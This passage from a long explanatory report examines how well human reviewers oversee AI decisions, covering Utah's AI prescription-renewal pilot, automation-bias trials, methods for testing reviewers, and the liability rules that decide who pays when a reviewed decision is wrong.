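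So out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctors approved 91, the second doctors approved about 6 more, and about 3 remained in doubt. Suppose the second doctors were always right and the first doctors missed nothing. The review then stopped 3 bad renewals and held up 6 good ones, so the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes, as Emanuel would predict. But a request for more information only delays a renewal. If a bad renewal does more than twice as much harm as a delay, the review was still worth having.

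Both percentages probably overstate how well the AI performed. The doctors worked for Doctronic and were checking the AI's recommendations, so they may sometimes have agreed out of deference. A second doctor looked only at the cases the first had questioned, so any bad renewal among the 91 would have gone unnoticed. Utah described the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild. It has also arranged outside validation of the data and removed one drug from the list.

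In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. Their reply addresses the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the later phases that the pilot is intended to reach.

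The board was comparing the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient carefully. Without the AI, some patients would get a hurried renewal or run out of medicine, and Doctronic argues that difficulty in getting prescriptions contributes to many preventable deaths. A fair test would compare the AI with what these patients would have received, including no renewal. It would also have to consider what information the AI has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' health records, which might show a reason to change the drug.

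In August, seven months after the agreement, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had not yet tested AI without review. Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment. In October it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that three more companies now have pilots and that two large health systems have joined. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

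### What an accuracy figure leaves out

An AI can be more accurate than a doctor on average but less accurate for some patients. In an invented example, 2 per cent of patients have unusual conditions. The AI gives the right answer for 99.9 per cent of ordinary patients and 60 per cent of unusual ones, while a doctor does so for 97 and 80 per cent. The AI's overall accuracy is 99.1 per cent and the doctor's is 96.7, but an unusual patient is twice as likely to get a wrong answer from the AI. Sending only the unusual patients to the doctor would raise overall accuracy to 99.5 per cent.

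To do this, a hospital has to recognise the unusual patients in advance, and an AI may be confident about a patient it has misjudged. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some that covered cases with atypical features. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson recalls working in a neurological intensive care unit, where something sometimes seemed wrong with a patient even though scans and scores showed no change. Ackerson acted on that instinct, and says the patients would have fared differently otherwise. The story leaves out any instincts that were mistaken, so it cannot show how reliable they are. Still, someone at the bedside can notice things that nobody has entered into the computer.

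A single AI system is also likely to make similar errors across many cases. A thousand doctors who renew prescriptions will make different mistakes, and a patient who doubts one doctor can ask another. If an AI system overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, it may do so for every patient who takes both, and a second clinic with the same software will repeat the error. The AI could still cause less harm in total than the doctors, and one correction to the software could protect everyone. But thousands of people might take the combination before anyone noticed, especially if no doctor was reviewing the renewals.

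Some decisions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't be measured. The insulin trial had a clear target, but a frail patient may reasonably refuse a treatment that the guidelines recommend. An AI that scores well for following guidelines could therefore give that patient the wrong advice. People who think a human should make life-altering decisions would object even if the advice were right.

Decisions that look technical can also involve value judgments. In Utah, the AI referred 28 per cent of renewal requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered about a third of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait and probably let through some renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Whoever changes the setting judges, for all patients at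 once, how many avoided waits would justify one bad renewal.

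## What makes a person's review effective?

Whether a person's review of an AI's output works depends mostly on what the organisation decides, including how long each case gets, what the screen shows, and what happens to a reviewer who objects. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the case and the system, control their own attention and actions, and want to prevent harm.

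A weakness in any of the four reduces the catch rate. A reviewer corrects a wrong output only if they are paying attention, notice the error, want to correct it and are able to. If each of these steps succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier ones have succeeded (an invented figure), the catch rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66.$$

If managers forbid overrides, the last number is zero and so is the catch rate, however well the organisation trains its reviewers.

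### How each condition fails

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about what happens when an organisation puts a person in charge of an automated system. In several of its cases, one of the four conditions is not met.

Reviewers need the power to change the result. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If one of an organisation's offices never overrides its system and others with similar cases do, someone there may be forbidding it. Recorded overrides that never change the result are another sign that reviewers lack power.

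*Knowledge.* In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received risk scores for severe partner violence, reportedly without enough training to interpret them. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition into three parts: the relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and understand what it means. Logs can show whether reviewers opened the evidence. Reviewers who opened it, had plenty of time and still missed an error probably did not know what to look for.

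*Self-control.* In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Sterz and colleagues point out that some oversight jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors towards the end of a shift, or after a long run of correct outputs, that is a sign their attention is slipping.

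The effectiveness of a review depends partly on what the reviewer is trying to achieve. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when they differed. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume more than accuracy. They could do this without wishing anyone harm. One sign of this problem is that reviewers recognise errors in a training exercise but let similar ones through when they have a target to meet.

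A reviewer may also recognise an error and let it through for a more innocent reason. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI was wrong but the trainee had rated the image correctly, the trainee still changed the recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases. The trainees may have doubted themselves when a patient's treatment seemed to depend on their decision. A hospital that checked only their ratings would have missed these mistakes.

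The EDPS's remaining cases include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS chose cases that had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often review fails. They do explain why adding a review step achieves little by itself, since the reviewer may lack the time, knowledge or permission to correct an error.

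### Should the person judge before seeing the AI's answer?

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot have copied it. This cognitive forcing did not help in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, but the study was small. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis first. The others answered first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them. In both groups the AI could compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise each one.

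| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

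This result is unsurprising because the AI outscored the unaided doctors, and doctors who deferred to it more would usually score higher. The trial did not plant errors, so it cannot show which group would have caught more. Seeing the AI's analysis also lowered some scores. Among doctors who answered before seeing it, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterwards in 36 per cent of cases but fell in 8 per cent.

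Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses influenced the AI's, even though its instructions were to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

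The best evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's answer comes from a Columbia University-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public assessed photographs of skin conditions. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first with a written explanation than when the doctors answered first. Both doctors and laypeople did worse on the images the AI got wrong if they had seen its answer first. Xu calls the effect "a form of automation bias" in the university's own account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI).

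However, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either group. The measure of deference is also rough, because each participant saw only two or three wrong outputs. Without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time, so many of those who counted as deferential would probably have got the same images wrong on their own. Wrong advice hardly reduced these doctors' accuracy, but that is not very reassuring, because their accuracy was already so low.

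None of these trials shows that answering first makes decisions more accurate overall, but recording a reviewer's first answer lets the organisation see how well they do without the AI, how often they change their mind, and whether the change was an improvement. It could get most of this information by requiring a first answer on a random sample of cases, which would take much less time than requiring one on every case.

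### Warnings about a particular output

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a reviewer decide which output to distrust. Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

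The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a percentage and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. The researchers averaged these reliability ratings from three AI models of different families. Doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

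This is the strongest evidence for any remedy here, because the trial tested professionals on wrong advice and compared them with a randomly chosen control group. The true gain could still be anything from negligible to large. If all of the gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The doctors received both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light would work without the figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy.

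The warnings may also work less well in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose a light turns red for 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of correct ones (invented figures). If half of the outputs are wrong, as in the trial, 89 per cent of red lights mark a wrong output. If one output in a hundred is wrong, 1,000 cases produce 8 correct red lights and 99 false alarms. A doctor who finds that more than nine in ten red lights are false alarms will probably stop looking at them.

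The three models that produce the rating could also make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, since companies train their models on similar material. The researchers' deliberate errors may have been easier for the models to detect than errors that AI makes naturally. Prompts that work on a small scale can also fail on a larger one. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts in electronic health records meant to steer doctors towards a guideline for older patients with diabetes. The prompts improved adherence by about five points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

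### Do explanations help?

An explanation ought to help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu and colleagues measured both effects in members of the public who were trying to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles:

| What the participant saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
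| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| The same, with an explanation written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations raised average accuracy more than the prediction alone did, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If these effects stayed the same with a different AI, explanations would give higher average accuracy whenever that AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. An organisation that judged explanations by average accuracy would therefore keep them, even though they made people worse at catching errors.

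Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors, by contrast, did best with a prediction and no explanation. They did on average, but the 8.1-point gap between bare predictions and written explanations was not statistically significant. The EDPS describes a less encouraging result about expertise. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians significantly less accurate.

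Some explanations do help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports better diagnoses when the AI gave explanations like a dermatologist's. A plausible reason for the mixed results is that an explanation helps when the reviewer can check it. A radiologist can examine the spot on a scan that the AI marked as a fracture, but a recruiter who reads that an applicant "lacks leadership potential" has no specific evidence to check.

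Showing people more of the AI's working does not necessarily help them find its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the combined advice more often, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75 per cent whether the conclusions agreed or not. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

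Explanations may also become harder to obtain, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### Training, time and incentives

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors still followed wrong advice after twenty hours of training. The content of the training may matter more than its length. According to the EDPS, research has found that people are less likely to rely on a system uncritically after they have experienced its failures in training. A hospital could therefore have new staff work through real cases in which its own tool was wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture for medical students with a practical exercise using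 a chatbot. Such exercises are promising, but employers have little evidence yet on how long the benefit lasts once the tool has been right for months.

People also need time to use what they have learned. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were about designing better software and did not measure how many mistakes participants caught, but their complaints should concern employers because someone who finds the work pointless is unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

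People can use AI advice better when they are rewarded for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people answered questions with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. With no reward for accuracy, they became more confident and much less accurate. When the researchers paid for correct answers, participants consulted the AI less, overrode it more often and got more answers right, but they still rarely admitted that they did not know.

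An employer could apply this by rewarding correct decisions where it can measure them. Many employers do nearly the opposite. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding. The employer could remove this disincentive by also asking for a short reason for a random sample of acceptances.

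### Sending people only some of the cases

If reviewers have too many cases, the organisation can hire more people or give each person fewer cases. Software can help reduce each person's cases by picking out those that most need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the AI gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The designers choose how often the set must contain the correct answer, for example 95 per cent of the time. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions of the person and the AI more accurate.

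The guarantee holds on average, not for each case, so a set with a single answer can be wrong, and in this arrangement nobody would look at it. A person who can choose only from the set also cannot correct it if the right answer is missing. The EDPS adds that errors may be concentrated among people whose cases the software never selects. An organisation that uses such a method should still have someone check a random sample of the cases it decides automatically to find out whether the selection works.

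Giving advice on fewer cases can also change how people respond to it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a financial decision experiment in which an AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when it came less often, apparently because constantly comparing it with their own view was tiring. Those who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less of it. All the advice was sound, so the experiment cannot show whether the confident participants would also have accepted more bad advice.

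### A review team for 400 cases a day

Consider an insurer whose AI recommends approving or refusing 400 claims a day. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In a trial run, a careful reviewer needs six minutes to read a file and compare it with the recommendation. The insurer therefore needs

$$400 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 2{,}400 \text{ minutes} = 40 \text{ reviewer-hours a day}.$$

If each person can review for six hours a day and spends the rest of the day on breaks, training and difficult cases, this takes seven people. If the insurer employs two, each file gets less than two minutes. In that case, the insurer should either send them fewer claims or stop describing the process as individual review.

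Seven people with enough time may still miss errors, so the insurer also has to test them. It can attach wrong recommendations to old claims whose correct outcome is known, then mix these claims in with the day's work. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. The insurer should tell its staff that tests take place and make sure no test claim leads to a real payment or refusal. It should plant wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by approving everything. The errors also need to resemble the AI's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make the team seem better at catching errors than it is.

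Suppose the insurer plants 30 errors in a month and the reviewers catch 24, a catch rate of 80 per cent. With so few tests, luck could have raised or lowered the result considerably. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of tests and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, the range is

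$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If reviewers catch 24 out of 30 errors in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. If they caught 240 out of 300, it would narrow to between 75 and 84 per cent, but the reviewing would take 30 hours instead of three. The monthly test is too small to judge individuals, because someone who caught five errors out of six could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

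Before the first test, the insurer should decide what result would make it stop using the AI. Otherwise managers who have already paid for the system will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The insurer could, for example, suspend the system if the team catches fewer than 20 of the 30 errors. A team that catches 80 per cent of errors on average would fail this test about 3 per cent of the time, a team that catches 65 per cent would fail roughly half the time, and a team that catches 50 per cent would fail about 95 per cent of the time. An insurer that considers 65 per cent dangerous would therefore need more tests or a stricter limit.

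Stopping the use of AI also has to be practical. If deciding a claim without AI takes 15 minutes, the insurer would need 100 staff hours a day, more than seven reviewers can supply. It should decide in advance whether to keep other trained staff available or accept a backlog.

The insurer also has to measure false overrides, where reviewers change a correct recommendation, by including old claims with correct recommendations. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 6 out of 200, or 3 per cent. If the AI is wrong about 20 of the day's 400 claims, reviewers with an 80 per cent catch rate correct 16 and leave 4. They also wrongly change about 11 of the 380 correct recommendations, so about 15 claims end up wrong instead of 20. But 6 out of 200 is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.4 per cent. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly change about 24 correct recommendations and about 28 claims would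 end up wrong, so the insurer does not yet know whether its reviewers are helping.

A good catch rate is not enough to make a person's review effective. In breast screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI first reader with a human one. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Yet final accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the AI first reader and 85.0 per cent with the human one, because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen, which left the second readers with more errors to correct.

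For the most serious claims, the insurer could have two people decide without seeing each other's answers. If each caught 80 per cent of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 per cent would get past both. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a misleading file can lead both people to the same mistake.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Planting errors takes effort, and many organisations instead count how often reviewers override the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS notes that this rate could reflect justified trust but also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgment.

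Two invented offices illustrate why. Each handles 1,000 cases and overrides the AI 20 times:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewers corrected | 16 | 16 |
| Correct outputs the reviewers changed | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 16% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 88 |

Office A has a good AI and attentive reviewers. Office B has a poor AI, and its reviewers let most of the AI's errors through. An auditor who examined every override would find 16 good ones and 4 bad ones in each office, and so could not tell the offices apart. They differ in the cases their reviewers accepted. To detect this, the auditor would have to plant errors or have someone independently decide a random sample of those cases.

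A high override rate does not prove that a person's review is good. The bail judges in Angelova's study overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but nine in ten of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

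## Who is blamed and who pays when a reviewed decision is wrong?

If a hospital's reviewers catch 80 per cent of the AI's errors, the other 20 per cent still reach patients. If one of those patients sues, the most visible person in the record is often a doctor who signed the decision but did not design the tool, choose it, or set the time allowed for checking its output.

### The moral crumple zone

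*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people can blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little power to prevent the failure. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame.

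One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when it needed to come down. The wings soon met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

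The French investigators' report covered the pilots' mistakes, their training, and the plane's feedback to the crew. American news coverage focused on the pilots. One typical news story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish accepts that the pilots could have saved the plane with a simple manoeuvre. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying without the computer's protection.

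Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault on their screens, and by the time the accidents became public, inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. A reviewer who signed a wrong decision has a weaker defence, because the record makes it look as if they could have stopped it.

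The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows that the party who pays can be different from the party who is blamed. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

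### Does review move responsibility onto doctors?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that something similar is happening in medicine. The US drug regulator, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. This assumes that clinicians already short of time can care for patients and also reliably detect the errors of a system they cannot inspect. If they can't, Toro-Tobon and colleagues say, "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without making patients safe.

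Others want responsibility to stay with the clinician. The research review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 13 papers that took this position, some because AI is still unreliable and hard to explain. Tomlin (2023), in *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era*, also wrote that clinicians should always keep liability for their tools. The best reason for this view, given by Parsons and Rodman, is that good treatment depends on the patient's circumstances and goals.

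But knowing the patient does not help a doctor discover that a software update has made the tool worse. Price (2026) concludes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that holding the physician ultimately responsible fits poorly with how modern medicine works. The evidence on how often reviewers catch errors supports one part of the *BMJ* argument, that review is an unreliable safeguard. Whether legal responsibility has also shifted depends on what a patient can claim from each party.

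### Negligence: the reviewer and the employer

A negligence claim against a doctor or official depends largely on whether they took reasonable care. To decide what is reasonable, Htin uses a formula that American courts often apply, named after the judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a second look at a scan costs £10 of a radiologist's time and would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £500,000 injury (invented figures). The expected loss is £500, so skipping the second look is negligent.

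The formula gives a different result when the AI detects patterns that no person can see. Htin points out that the burden of checking such an output is effectively infinite, so a doctor who fails to check it is not negligent. The patient would have to claim compensation from someone else.

Htin writes that officials can be blamed for either overriding or following a risk score. A social worker who overrides the score before a tragedy is blamed for ignoring the data, while one who follows a discriminatory score is blamed for enforcing its bias.

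An employer can be liable for its own negligence as well as for an employee's. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says a healthcare organisation may become liable by using untested or unsafe tools, training staff badly, or providing too little oversight. A hospital that allows ten seconds for each scan has made the £10 precaution impossible, so a claim about a missed bleed should be at least partly against the hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that, in practice, clinicians remain exposed to legal claims while manufacturers often disclaim liability.

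### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will soon make such disclaimers much less useful. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

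Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard for a patient, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.
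- A contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a defective thyroid tool flags a cyst and a doctor carelessly accepts the flag, the patient can still recover the full loss from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

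A warning that "a doctor must check every result" may not help the manufacturer either. Under the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. A patient's lawyer could argue that automation bias is such a lapse, though no court has yet decided this. The preamble also holds manufacturers liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and it causes harm, which covers much of what worried Matthias about learning machines.

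"Manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues mention that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, so a hospital could be liable as both a manufacturer and an employer.

But the directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. A rejected job applicant therefore has no claim under it. Neither does a man whose neighbours saw police arrest him after a false face match, unless the experience made him ill. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries may drop this defence, but when the law firm Covington reviewed national laws and drafts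 on its blog Inside Privacy in August 2026, most had kept it.

Each country also has to put the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

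A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, such as those suing a company that used an AI system carelessly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. A year later, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, people with claims outside the Product Liability Directive depend mostly on national law.

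### An AI with malpractice insurance

Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we will take the risk." *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* (Salivio, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the policy gives the AI the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

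This is clearer than asking a doctor to guarantee the system. A patient harmed by a renewal would know whom to claim from, and the insurer would have its own reason to examine the AI's errors, since it has to set a premium. Htin adds that insurers see claims from many companies and may notice patterns that one company would miss or hide. But the software bears no responsibility, because the company pays the premium and the insurer pays the claim. Nor does the policy oblige anyone to explain a bad renewal to the patient. And as long as doctors approve every renewal, as they do in the pilot's first phase, a patient could still sue the doctor.

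### Jurors and the missed bleed

Very few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have tested how jurors might decide them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read one of four versions with different information about it. They were less likely to find the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if the AI had also missed it than if the AI had found it.

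The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The exact figures come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*:

| How the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who sided with the patient |
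|---|---|
| Once, after the AI had flagged it | 74.7% |
| Twice, before and after seeing the flag | 52.9% |
| Without AI | 56.3% |

The 282 jurors saw only the first two versions, so the last figure comes from a separate group and is a looser comparison.

These results give radiologists a reason to defer. Take a radiologist who cares only about lawsuits and sees no bleed on a flagged scan. Let $q$ be the chance that there is one anyway, $\pi$ the chance of losing the resulting case, $D$ the cost of losing, and $c$ the trouble of ordering a further scan. Ordering it is worthwhile if

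$$q > \frac{c}{\pi D}.$$

If $\pi$ rises from 56.3 to 74.7 per cent, this threshold falls by a quarter. A radiologist who would otherwise order another scan at a 4 per cent chance of a bleed would order one at 3 per cent. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since a radiologist who has seen a flag has more evidence than one who has not, though how much more depends on how often the tool raises false alarms. Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more lenient in the earlier research. They also judged only cases in which the flag was right, and real juries will have the same one-sided view because patients do not sue over a false alarm that a doctor correctly dismissed. An AI flag also points out the abnormality in advance, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist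 Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it.

Reading every scan twice could reduce a hospital's legal risk without helping it find more bleeds. In the invented case, the patient suffered the same brain damage whether the scan was read once or twice. Trials in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer have not shown that this makes final decisions more accurate.

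Juries are not the only people who react like this. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose had been. The 1,202 US adults gave these average ratings:

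| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

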